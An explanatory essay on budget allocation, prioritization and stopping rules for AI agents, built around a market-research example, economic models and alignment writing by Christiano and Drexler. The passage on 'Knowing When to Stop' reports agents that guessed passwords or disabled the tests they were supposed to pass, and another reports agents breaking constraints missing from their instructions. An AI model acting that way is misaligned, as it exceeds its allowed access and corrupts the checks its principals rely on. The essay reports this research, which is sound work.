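# Budget allocation, prioritization and stopping rules in AI task planning

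## What does an agent decide when it splits a budget and stops?

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It may search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. These actions use up resources, so an agent with a broad goal has to decide how much to spend on each part of the work, which parts to do first or leave out, and when the work is finished.

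Suppose the owner of a small firm that makes batteries for cargo bikes asks an agent to research the European market and write a report. The owner is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The harness is the software that runs the model's loop, supplies its tools and enforces limits. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the loop: the software supplies context, the model acts through tools, and the cycle repeats until someone decides that the task is done. Sizing the market, listing competitors and reading up on safety rules are subtasks, parts of the larger goal that the agent plans or carries out separately. The whole request is an open-ended goal because its description does not fix the point at which the agent has achieved it, so a report of four pages or two hundred could answer it.

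Commercial systems already work this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that reads the query, plans the research and gives each subagent a piece of the question. The lead agent then combines the findings and decides whether to do more research. If more is needed, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise, it passes the material to another agent that adds citations. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and carried on when they already had enough information. The developers then added effort rules to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but a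 research agent still has to make the same decisions.

### Allocation, prioritization and stopping

An agent decides how much of the budget each subtask gets (allocation), which subtasks come first and which to drop (prioritization), and when to end a subtask or the whole job (stopping). These decisions are easy to confuse because a single plan can settle all of them.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) tests this kind of plan. It gives a model a set of problems, the points each is worth, and a total budget in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Before attempting any problem, the model must commit to one ordered list with a token amount for each entry. It drops a problem by leaving it off the list. The order matters because the budget may run out before the end of the list, and each token amount is also the cutoff for that problem. To make the plan, the model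 has to forecast whether it can solve each problem and how many tokens that would take, then choose which problems to attempt and in what order.

Each problem in this test comes with a point value, but the market-research agent is not given values for its topics, such as 30 points for safety rules and 50 for competitors.

*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a coding agent reviews several proposed code changes under one usage limit. The agent has to estimate which changes deserve more analysis and when to stop or defer a review. The paper treats the general case as a knapsack problem, the textbook puzzle of packing the most valuable load into a bag of fixed size. For each problem *i*, the agent picks a level of effort *e*ᵢ, which has a cost *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) and a reward *r*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ). It tries to maximize the total reward while keeping the total cost within the budget *B*.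 Here too, the rewards are an input.

Stopping is harder to plan in advance because the evidence for it appears during the run. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, separates two questions that an agent faces throughout a run: which action to take next, and whether it has already done enough. An agent that continues too long wastes calls, while one that stops too early presents a half-supported result as its final answer. Stopping work on one item also frees budget for others. If the agent gives up on finding last year's sales figures for Portugal, it can spend the rest of that item's budget on the chapter on competitors.

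### Internal and external budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's internal and external budgets. The internal budget is the computation the agent may use, which the paper counts in tokens. If the model produces *c*ₜ tokens at turn *t*, the sum of *c*ₜ over the run must not exceed a cap *B*. In the paper's set-up, a run that exceeds the cap ends there and counts as a failure.

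The external budget is what the agent's actions may use up in the world, such as money, time or stock. It usually has several interacting dimensions, each with its own limit. In a warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from company data, holding more goods raises revenue but uses up storage space, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later.

For the battery maker, the internal budget covers reading and drafting, while the external one might cover a €400 industry database and the days until a board meeting. The agent can trade one for the other, since buying the database might save a night of searching. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on listed prices, such as the price of tokens, and partly on how much a day's delay before the board meeting would matter, which the owner has to specify.

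Spending on AI use and agents' spending on outside purchases are both now large enough to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that American ChatGPT Plus subscribers can let Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, make purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT.

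A limit on either budget can be hard or advisory. The harness enforces a hard cap by ending the run when the count reaches the limit. An advisory target is a number in the instructions, which the model may exceed. Al Nazi and Dipta score the same plans under both arrangements. With advisory allotments, each problem uses as many tokens as it needs, and only the total budget is enforced. With hard allotments, a problem earns points only if its allotment covers the tokens it needs, and the full allotment is deducted from the budget either way. Suppose a problem takes 3,200 tokens and the model allots it 3,000. Under the advisory rule, the model solves it and exceeds the allotment by 200. Under the hard rule, it earns no points and uses up 3,000 tokens. Allotting 10,000 would earn the points but tie up 6,800 tokens that other problems could have used. The models' plans scored substantially worse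 under hard allotments. Hard caps on subtasks protect the principal from runaway token use, but they also increase the harm from bad forecasts.

It can be unclear which kind of limit a user has set. For example, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal. This clause is closer to an advisory target than a hard cap because, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a second model judges it by reading the conversation.

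### Four reasons to stop

An agent can stop because the work meets its completion criterion (what must be true for the task to count as done), because the budget is gone, because further work looks futile, or because the principal must decide something. The battery maker should read the report differently in each case, even if the text is identical.

Reaching a budget limit is the stopping condition that people and software most often confuse with completion. *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, states that the two are different. At the limit, the agent should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and what blocked it, and name the next useful step. Wang and colleagues likewise call caps on turns or iterations a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

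They also surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks to find out what normally ends a run. In 13 of them, the model ends it by producing a marker phrase, calling a special "final answer" tool, or taking a turn without calling any tool. A turn without a tool call is weak evidence that the task is done. In OpenHands, a coding agent whose source code Wang and colleagues read, a text reply with no tool call sets the status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands has a separate "stuck" status, but an agent that replies this way halfway through a task is still recorded as finished.

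Futility is harder to judge because it requires a forecast. The evaluator in Claude Code can return three verdicts on a goal (not yet met, met, impossible), and the third ends the run as a failure. Liu also separates "complete" from "stuck", and notes that a failed completion check does not prove that recovery is impossible, so an agent needs a separate rule for deciding that. Neither scheme really covers a milder kind of futility, where more work would help but not enough to justify the time. For example, another ten hours might well produce a better estimate of Portuguese sales, but not one worth ten hours. Unlike "impossible", which is a claim about the world, this judgment depends on what else could be done in those ten hours and how much the owner cares about Portugal.

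Agents sometimes work until their budget runs out instead of judging when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with a stated limit on their actions queried a source that kept failing. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many tool calls, without succeeding more often.

The remaining reason is that the agent needs the principal. Sometimes only a person can remove an obstacle, such as an expired login. In other cases the agent could go either way but the choice belongs to the principal, such as whether the report should cover Britain or whether a €400 database is worth buying.

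*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents software repair tasks they could normally solve, but broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agent's own tool results were enough to establish this after an average of seven or eight steps, out of a budget of 80. Agents gathered this evidence in 98.6% of runs with such blockers, yet in 33.5% they kept going until the budget ran out, an error the paper calls over-persistence. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Adding a tool for handing the job to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led to a few premature handoffs, where the agent gave up on a fault that a retry would have cleared.

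These blockers, though, are all faults in the agent's environment, such as a missing software package or a full disk. No agent in the experiment had to work out what the principal wanted, so the results don't show how well agents recognize a choice that is not theirs to make. OpenAI promises something similar for its Dots agents, which it says will message their users with "progress, questions, or decisions that need you", according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

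*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and IT systems, recommends making stop rules explicit and mechanically enforceable. This is plainly right for stopping when the budget is spent or required evidence is missing. It is less clear what mechanical rule could determine when continuing is not worth it.

### Goals with a checkable end and goals without one

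"Make this test pass" has a checkable end because anyone can run the test, while "Improve the codebase" has none. OpenAI's guide draws the same contrast between two goals for speeding up a shop's checkout page. The weak goal is "Improve performance", while the strong one requires a 95th-percentile response time below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. Under the strong goal, the agent is not done if it cuts the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it gets below 120 but breaks a correctness test.

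*Planning Horizon*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes planners that look ahead a fixed number of stages from those with an indefinite horizon, where the number is finite but not known beforehand, and those with an infinite horizon, which plan to continue forever. Fixing a test has an indefinite horizon, because the agent knows what counts as finished but not how many steps it will take. The system that keeps a legged robot upright has an infinite one. "Improve the codebase" falls between the two. Someone is paying for the work, so it has to end, but the goal doesn't determine when.

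The market report is a mixed case. A program can check that the file exists, every chapter is there and each figure has a source. For research goals, OpenAI recommends setting the standard of evidence beforehand and ending with a report that separates confirmed findings from approximations, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. This makes the result much easier to audit, but it does not determine how many hours the agent should spend trying to turn an approximation into a confirmed finding.

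A checkable stopping point still depends on a judgment about how much is enough. The 120-millisecond target is precise, but nothing in the code makes 120 right rather than 150. Someone chose it, either because they thought the extra speed was worth the work or because it was a round number.

People can reasonably disagree about whether dividing a goal into bounded subtasks removes the value judgments. One view is that it does, because an agent told to list the ten largest competitors with their revenues, spend at most €5 and stop when the table is full needs competence but no opinion about what matters to the firm. The opposing view is that someone still had to choose ten competitors, a €5 limit and competitors ahead of safety rules, so whoever set the bounds made the judgments instead. In Anthropic's research system, the developers set some of the bounds by writing rules for how much effort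 to use, and the lead agent set others by dividing the query into subtasks.

Liu's experiment illustrates the second view. Liu built a checker that lets an agent declare a task complete only if recorded evidence supports every item in a task contract, which the agent does not write. The checker approved none of 288 test cases with deliberate faults, while the main comparison system approved 252. But as Liu acknowledges, a contract can omit a relevant requirement. If the battery maker's contract leaves out transport rules for lithium cells, the checker will approve a report that omits them.

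A defender of bounded subtasks might answer that moving the judgments is the point, since a principal who sets the bounds in writing keeps control of them and can inspect them later. That answer is strongest when the principal does set the bounds and they still suit what the agent finds during the work. It is weaker when the agent sets the bounds itself. People still dispute whether any person or machine can set good bounds for the subtasks without knowing what the principal values in the whole task.

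## Why do these decisions depend on what the principal values?

Suppose that the battery maker's report has only two subtasks. Coverage means describing more of the market, and fact-checking means confirming what the draft already contains. The agent has at most 10 hours. If it spends *x* hours on coverage and *y* hours on fact-checking, the report is worth

*a*√*x* + *b*√*y*

to the owner. A unit of value could be, say, €100 of benefit to the firm. The square roots give both subtasks diminishing returns, since the first hour of fact-checking catches the glaring errors and the ninth catches very few. The weights *a* and *b* each combine how productive the work is with how much the owner cares about the result. An agent can learn about productivity from the work itself. The work won't reveal whether the owner would rather have a broad report with a few wrong figures or a narrow one with none.

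### Splitting the hours

The marginal value of a subtask is the benefit of spending a little more on it. For coverage it is *a*/(2√*x*), and for fact-checking it is *b*/(2√*y*). Let both weights be 4, and suppose the agent plans 9 hours of coverage and 1 of fact-checking. The marginal value is then about 0.67 per hour for coverage and 2 per hour for fact-checking, so the agent should move time to fact-checking. Moving one hour raises the report's value from 16 to about 17. Moving more time keeps raising the value until the two rates are equal, at 5 hours each, where the value is about 17.9.

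Under the equal-marginal-value rule, an agent divides its time so that marginal value is the same across all the subtasks that get any. Economists have applied the rule to household spending since the nineteenth century, comparing marginal value per euro where goods have different prices. Zilberstein (1994) derived it in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* for robots that must divide a fixed time between two stages of work, such as diagnosing a fault and then treating it. If the quality of the result is the sum of the two stages' qualities, the best split is where an extra moment would improve either stage equally.

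Now suppose the owner cares twice as much about coverage as about fact-checking, so that *a* = 8 and *b* = 4. If the agent uses all 10 hours, the best split is 8 hours on coverage and 2 on fact-checking, where both marginal values are about 1.4. Coverage gets four times the hours for twice the weight, and the report is worth 28.3. An agent that swapped the weights would also swap the hours, and its report would be worth 22.6, a fifth less. An even split would lose only about 5%. Dividing the time equally is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent that knows nothing about the owner's priorities, but an agent that knows them can do better.

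### Deciding when to stop

The owner may have other uses for the agent's time, such as a grant application. The value of the best of these is the opportunity cost of an hour on the report. The agent should stop when the next hour's marginal value falls below that cost. With both weights at 4, the best plan depends heavily on what the hour is worth elsewhere:

| Value of an hour elsewhere | Coverage | Fact-checking | Left unspent |
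|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 hours | 5 hours | none |
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours |

In the top row, the owner would ideally want 16 hours spent on each subtask, so the limit ends the work early. The request, the agent and the rate of progress are the same in every row.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works out this stopping condition for computer reasoning under time pressure. In its example, a program refines its answer while a doctor waits to choose a treatment, and the patient bears the cost of the delay. The program should stop when the answer is improving no faster than the cost of delay is growing. In one numerical case, doubling the cost of delay cuts the ideal run time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, with the same problem and algorithm. Economic models of search use a related condition, in which the searcher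 accepts the first option above a threshold called a reservation value.

Zilberstein proves that an agent can safely look only one step ahead, stopping the first time another moment of thinking would do less good than the delay would do harm, provided that returns diminish and the harm from each extra moment of delay either grows steadily or stays constant, as in the report example. But returns do not always diminish from the start. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's accuracy on maths problems followed an S-shaped curve. Below some number of tokens the model got almost nothing right, then accuracy rose steeply before levelling off.

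Suppose a chapter on transport rules for lithium cells is worth nothing until the agent has spent four hours reading the regulations, and is then worth 10. An agent that looks only one hour ahead would never begin, because the first hour adds nothing. The agent should instead compare the whole chapter with four hours of other work. If an hour is worth 1 elsewhere, the other work is worth 4 and the agent should write the chapter. If an hour is worth 3, the other work is worth 12 and the agent should leave the chapter out. Wan and colleagues build this comparison into their method, which gives some problems no tokens. The value of time therefore affects which subtasks the agent attempts as well as how long it spends on them.

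### The shadow price of a limit

The shadow price of a limited resource is the gain in total value from having one more unit of it. For the owner who values an hour at 0.5, the agent stops at the 10-hour limit while the marginal value of both subtasks is still 0.89. Raising the limit slightly would gain the difference between 0.89 and 0.5, or about 0.39 per hour, which is the limit's shadow price. For the owner who values an hour at 1, the agent leaves 2 hours unused, so the limit does not bind and its shadow price is zero.

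Even when the shadow price is zero, each hour spent on the report takes up time that would be worth 1 to this owner elsewhere. An hour's value elsewhere and the shadow price of the limit are easy to confuse because some papers use the same term for both. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), which concerns software that chooses a language model for each incoming task, defines the shadow price as the opportunity cost of consuming one unit of budget. That definition fits its setting, where the aim is to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget runs out and leftover money adds nothing to the objective. The battery maker has uses for time outside the job, so the full opportunity cost of an hour is its value elsewhere plus the shadow price of the limit, or 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89 for the first owner.

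Wan and colleagues show that a single shadow price can coordinate a batch of work. In the best allocation, every problem that gets tokens keeps receiving them until the marginal value of more tokens equals the shadow price, which approaches zero as the budget becomes abundant. In principle, a lead agent could give its subagents a shadow price instead of explaining all of the firm's plans to them.

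Setting a budget can also be equivalent to putting a fixed value on each unit of the resource. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that, for a model that may refuse to answer questions, capping the total number of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each one. In the report example with equal weights, "spend at most 8 hours" and "an hour is worth 1 elsewhere" both lead to 4 hours on each subtask. An owner who sets a sensible cap has therefore already told the agent something about the value of its time.

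But the equivalence holds only for the work the owner foresaw. If coverage turns out to be twice as productive as expected, *a* rises to 8, and at a price of 1 the report would now justify 20 hours. An agent that knew the price could tell the owner this, but one that knew only the cap would stop at 8 hours without knowing whether the owner would want more.

### What the request leaves out

A request such as "Research the European market and write a report" doesn't specify the weights or the value of an hour. People who build tests for research agents face the same problem, because they can't score a report without deciding what counts. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had people with AI training write the scoring criteria for each question and weight every item by its importance. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead prompts a language model to choose task-specific weights for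 coverage, insight, instruction following and clarity. Both methods produce usable weights, but the person asking for the report might choose different ones.

The right weights also vary by field. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity. DRACO's scoring rules include more penalties in medicine and law than in the other eight fields. In the report example, *b* would be higher for those two fields.

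Besides weights, the agent needs exchange rates between time, money and quality. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, write the total cost of answering one query as

*C* + *λ*ₗ*L* + *λ*ₑ*E*

where *C* is the bill in dollars, *L* is the waiting time in seconds, and *E* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The prices come from the user: *λ*ₑ is what the user would pay to avoid one error, and *λ*ₗ is what the user would pay to save one second. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes. There an error might cost more than $100 and a minute's wait only $1. For a web shop's search engine an error might cost $1, but customers leave if the page is a fraction of a second slow.

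Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning models, which work at length before they answer, with cheaper, faster models on hard maths questions. When waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice if an error cost more than $0.20. When waiting cost $10 a minute, they were the better choice only if an error cost more than about $100. These thresholds are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the choice still depends on the cost of an error and the cost of waiting.

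They also show how a user might estimate a price, using malpractice payouts and error rates to calculate that a wrong diagnosis costs about $333. This is a useful starting point for a hospital that has no figure, but it counts only what doctors and their insurers pay out and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Someone who adopts the figure is therefore judging whose losses matter.

The principal's attitude to risk is a separate input to these decisions. Suppose the agent could spend its next hour on public trade statistics, which will certainly add 4 to the report's value, or on tracking down an unpublished industry survey, which has an even chance of adding 9 or nothing. The survey adds more on average (4.5), but a principal who must show the board something on Monday might still prefer the statistics. Uncertain costs matter even to a principal who is indifferent to risk, because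 one unexpectedly long response can use up the budget for all the tasks after it. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* includes this danger in the cost of an action. An agent can estimate the danger from past runs, but it can't estimate from them how much the principal would mind having nothing to show the board.

Finally, the agent needs to know what else the owner could do with any unused budget. The request for a market report doesn't mention the grant application, yet the application may determine whether the agent should work for 2 hours or 10. The formal methods do not solve this problem. Zilberstein's robot uses a utility function to weigh the value of more thinking against the time it takes, but that function "is given as part of the problem description".

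### When the principal's wider values hardly matter

Some tasks require few of these decisions. In an essay on the subject matter of economics, Robbins (1932) listed the conditions that together force people to choose: they have several ends, they lack the time or means to achieve all of them, the means could serve more than one end, and the ends differ in importance. Someone with "ample time and ample means" for everything they want does not have to choose.

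Robbins also considered means that are scarce but have no alternative use, like manna from heaven that nobody could trade or save. A token allowance that expires at midnight is similar. Its opportunity cost is zero, so the agent may as well keep using it as long as more work improves the report. The owner's other plans no longer matter, but the agent still needs *a* and *b* to divide the tokens.

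When a task has a clearly defined end state, the agent also doesn't need to know how much the owner values breadth and accuracy. Horvitz and Breese distinguish utility-directed computation, which weighs the quality of a result against the loss from delay, from goal-directed computation, where the result is fixed in advance and the only aim is to reach it quickly. An agent told to make a test pass is doing goal-directed computation, because the test either passes or fails. The owner's values matter only if the test keeps failing and the agent has to consider giving up.

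Ample resources have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues gave a small language model a stream of mostly easy maths problems. With an average of 256 tokens per problem, their method solved 33% and splitting the tokens evenly solved 9%. With 2,048, both solved 49%. Each problem also counted equally, so nobody had to decide which ones mattered. Computation can also cost so little that few principals would want an agent to deliberate over it. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the most accurate models cost on average less than $0.25 per task, a fraction of what a person would earn for the same work in an online experiment.

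Sometimes one option is better on every measure. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 research agents on breadth, which is how many of a topic's main directions a report covers, and on depth, which is how far it follows each one. Claude Opus 5 came first on both, so a user choosing on those two scores would pick it however they weighted them. The choice between the next two agents depends on the weights, because Grok 4.5 scored higher than o3 Deep Research on breadth (49.1 against 45.8) but slightly lower on depth (53.7 against 54.3). The scores also leave out cost, and an agent that is best on quality may no longer be best on every measure once price is included.

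A sceptic could argue that a rough guess at the owner's values is enough even where tradeoffs exist. Zellinger and Thomson provide some support for this, since they found that the same model is often best over a wide range of prices. They advise firms that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because errors probably cost far more than running the model. Small mistakes also matter little in the report example. If an hour is worth 1 elsewhere and the agent uses all 10 hours instead of stopping at 8, the owner loses only about 0.1 out of a net gain of 8.

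Larger mistakes can wipe out the gain entirely. Suppose the agent assumes that an hour is worth 1 when it is really worth 2. It works for 8 hours and produces a report worth 16, which is what those hours were worth elsewhere. The owner gains nothing, whereas stopping after 2 hours would have left a net gain of 4. If the agent used all 10 hours, the owner would have been better off without a report. Mistakes about prices affect the choice of a model less than the choice of a stopping time. There are only a few models to choose from, so the same one can stay best while prices change a lot, but the best number of hours shifts with every change in price. A rough estimate is therefore often enough, but it can't be far off, and the request may give the agent little information to base it on.

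### How often open-ended work meets these conditions

There is no direct count, but the evidence suggests that whole open-ended jobs seldom meet these conditions, while their parts often do. Clear end states are rare partly because of how developers choose tasks for agents. According to *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to start with the simplest solution and reserve agents for open-ended tasks. Developers who follow this advice will handle many tasks with clear end states without an agent. The same paper lists explicit success criteria or intermediate checks as one of several features that make a task a strong candidate for an agent. Jobs chosen this way will often have parts that can be checked, even if the whole is harder to judge.

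Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026) cite open-ended research as a task whose outcome is hard to verify. They also expect highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, to need a human to specify values and give repeated feedback. Everyday requests raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips, where one request may have several valid results. Its designers had to write success criteria for each task before the agents began, which ordinary users rarely do.

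People leave out things they care about. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 203 cases in which three junior researchers, using a research agent for two weeks, rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final version contained information that was missing from the first. A third of those 176 first versions lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison, and 45% lacked limits on scope. The sample is small, and it probably overstates how often first requests fall short because it includes only questions that people came back to. But the comparison misses preferences that users left out of both versions, and the value of an hour is likely to be one of those.

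A missing input does not necessarily stop the agent. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred parts of task descriptions. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, which at least made the gap easy to notice. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more runs than with the full description, but every completed run broke the removed constraints.

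Resources are often ample for short tasks but much less often for long ones. A quarter of a dollar is negligible, but the $2,400 of AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day is not, and cheap tokens don't extend the battery maker's deadline or pay for the €400 database. An option is also less likely to be best in every respect once time and money are included, because more checking nearly always takes more time. An AI may need only the owner's instruction to fill in a table of ten competitors, but whether it should spend the next three hours checking that table or looking for an eleventh competitor still depends on *a* and *b*.

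## Does the agent need all of the principal's values or only a local summary?

A lead agent that divides the battery maker's report among subagents could give each one everything it knows about the firm or only a local summary, such as a number of hours, a price per hour, or a description of what counts as finished. Few owners could write down everything they value, but most could name a budget. If summaries are enough, an agent can do open-ended work well while knowing very little about its principal.

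### Intent alignment and narrow value learning

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. This standard, known as intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives and not how much it knows. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned but mistaken if the operator really prefers oranges.

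By the same standard, an agent is aligned if it spends 8 hours on coverage and 2 on fact-checking because it believes the owner cares most about breadth. If the owner actually gives accuracy twice the weight of breadth, the report is worth a fifth less than it could have been. Intent alignment therefore doesn't tell us how much an agent needs to know. Christiano accepts this, writing that more knowledge makes an assistant better without making it more aligned.

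The definition also doesn't require the agent to look after everything the owner cares about. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants their own parents to be well looked after but doesn't intend an employee to do it. Likewise, the battery maker's agent shouldn't drop the report and start on the grant application, even if the application matters more. The owner's other plans matter to this agent mainly because they determine how valuable its hours would be if spent elsewhere.

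*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, another essay by Christiano, discusses how much an AI should learn about a person. An ambitious learner would learn the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own. A narrow learner would learn the subgoals the person already has, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones.

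Christiano thinks the ambitious approach is hard partly because people are uncertain and inconsistent about large questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The narrow approach avoids most of these questions, and Christiano argues that it can achieve more than it first appears to. People have clear intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and keeping control of their AI systems, and an AI could pursue those with all its ingenuity. It could also help people think about what they want by catching errors in their reasoning.

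For budgets, narrow learning could mean observing how the owner usually divides their time and doing the same. The owner's habits already reflect their priorities, so the agent wouldn't have to work those out. This is a sensible way to start, but habits also reflect how long each task takes a person. An owner might spend a week reading and an afternoon checking facts because reading is slow. An agent reads quickly, so it should probably divide its time differently even if its priorities are the same.

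An owner who has never commissioned a market report has no habit for the agent to copy. *What is narrow value learning?* describes the general limit: the narrow approach produces the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. Christiano has a related doubt. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people do, and people will eventually want to use them, but an AI that corrects only the errors its user would recognise can't offer such plans.

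### Services with limits on scope and time

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services could do whatever people might want from a single general agent. Each service would perform tasks of limited scope and duration. A translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, however intelligent it is. Drexler thinks that "essentially all practical tasks" are limited in this way or can be made so, including consulting users about their preferences, supplying resources and monitoring quality.

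Drexler's main test case is medical research. Other researchers had warned that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. He replies that nobody needs to give one agent that goal. Separate systems could develop techniques, run experiments, model biological processes and manage projects, and people could automate all this without first defining human welfare.

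The argument is convincing for translation but less so for allocation. Drexler writes that services must finish their tasks "without undue cost or delay", and whether a delay is undue depends on what else people could do with the time. He doesn't claim otherwise, and his account of medical research says that choosing between proposals means weighing their costs and benefits to people as well as their technical merits. It also says that investing resources requires strong human oversight. AI systems would help the overseers by predicting what people would approve of and directing the overseers' limited attention to the plans that most need it.

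Critics of bounded subtasks argue that whoever sets the bounds makes the value judgment. Drexler could agree, since he wants people to set the important bounds. They disagree about whether people can keep doing so. Drexler separates tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, where speed favours AI control, from strategic decisions, where people have time to choose. Dividing ten hours among subagents fits neither category well. A lead agent may revise the split every few minutes, too often for the owner to approve each change, yet the right split depends on the owner's priorities.

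Drexler also suggests that when an AI is unsure of people's preferences, it should offer a set of options instead of choosing one. It would leave out any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. In the report example, this removes only plans that waste time, because every extra hour of coverage means one less hour of fact-checking. The owner could choose from a short list of splits, but ten subtasks with three possible levels of effort each give 59,049 plans, and shortening that list requires judging which differences the owner would care about.

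Some work is also hard to divide at all. Someone writing the report's conclusions has to keep the whole market in mind, and can't assemble those conclusions from separate verdicts on each country.

### Dividing a budget in two stages

Economists have worked out when a household can divide its spending this way. Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, considered a household whose spending falls into branches, such as food and clothing. Its overall satisfaction has the form

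*U* = *F*(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ)

where each *f* turns the quantities of all the goods in one branch into a single number, and *F* combines these numbers. The household first divides its income among the branches. It then spends each branch's money without looking at what it buys in the others.

*Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) explains that this procedure involves several claims, which hold under different conditions. A household can spend correctly within a branch, knowing only that branch's budget and prices, exactly when its preferences have the form above, which economists call weakly separable. With such preferences, the rate at which the household would trade one item of clothing for another does not depend on what it eats or where it lives.

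In the report example, a subagent with 8 hours for coverage might have to divide them between Germany and Portugal. If *h* hours on either country are worth 4√*h*, it should spend 4 hours on each. Suppose that Portuguese sales figures are unreliable, so that work on Portugal is worth only half as much unless someone checks the figures. Without checking, the best split is 6.4 hours on Germany and 1.6 on Portugal. The subagent therefore can't divide its budget correctly unless it knows whether the fact-checker will check those figures.

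Setting the branch budgets is harder. Blackorby and colleagues report the economist Lawrence Lau's result that correct branch budgets exist for practically any preferences, as long as the household knows every individual price. They consider this result almost empty, since finding the budgets may mean solving the whole problem first. A method that let the household use one price for food and one for clothing would be much more useful.

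Gorman showed in 1959 that, for weakly separable preferences, this shortcut works in only two cases. In the simpler case, the household divides each branch's budget in the same proportions however large that budget is. In the other, total value is the sum of the branches' values, and each branch meets a looser technical condition.

The report example fits the simpler case, so a single weight can represent a whole area of work. Suppose coverage means describing four countries, each worth 4√*h* for *h* hours of work. Dividing *x* hours equally gives each country *x*/4 hours, for a total value of 4 × 4√(*x*/4), or 8√*x*. The lead agent therefore needs only the weight 8, not the number of countries, to set the budget for coverage. The subagent needs to know only how many hours it receives, so both can work from a summary. The threshold case from the previous section, a chapter worth nothing until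 the agent has read for four hours, does not fit, because the lead agent would have to know about that chapter individually.

### Using a price instead of a budget

The lead agent could also tell its subagents the minimum value per hour, *p*, that further work must add, and let each decide how long to work. Each subagent stops when the marginal value of its work falls to *p*. For the owner who cares twice as much about coverage as about fact-checking, with *a* = 8, *b* = 4 and 10 hours available, that means (*a*/2*p*)² hours of coverage and (*b*/2*p*)² hours of fact-checking.

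The lead agent can find the right price by trial. At a price of 1, the subagents ask for 16 hours and 4 hours, twice what is available. At a price of 2, they ask for 4 and 1, which leaves half the time unused. At about 1.41, they ask for 8 and 2, which is the best split. The lead agent only has to add up the requests, so it doesn't need to know how much the owner values breadth or accuracy. Neither the coverage subagent nor the fact-checker needs to know how much the owner values the other's goal.

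The owner's tradeoff still affects the price. For a limit of *H* hours, the price is

*p* = √(*a*² + *b*²) / (2√*H*)

so it depends on both weights. If the owner comes to value accuracy as much as breadth, *b* rises to 8 and the price to about 1.79. The coverage subagent then reduces its work from 8 hours to 5, although nothing about coverage has changed. It responds correctly to a change in the owner's priorities that it knows nothing about.

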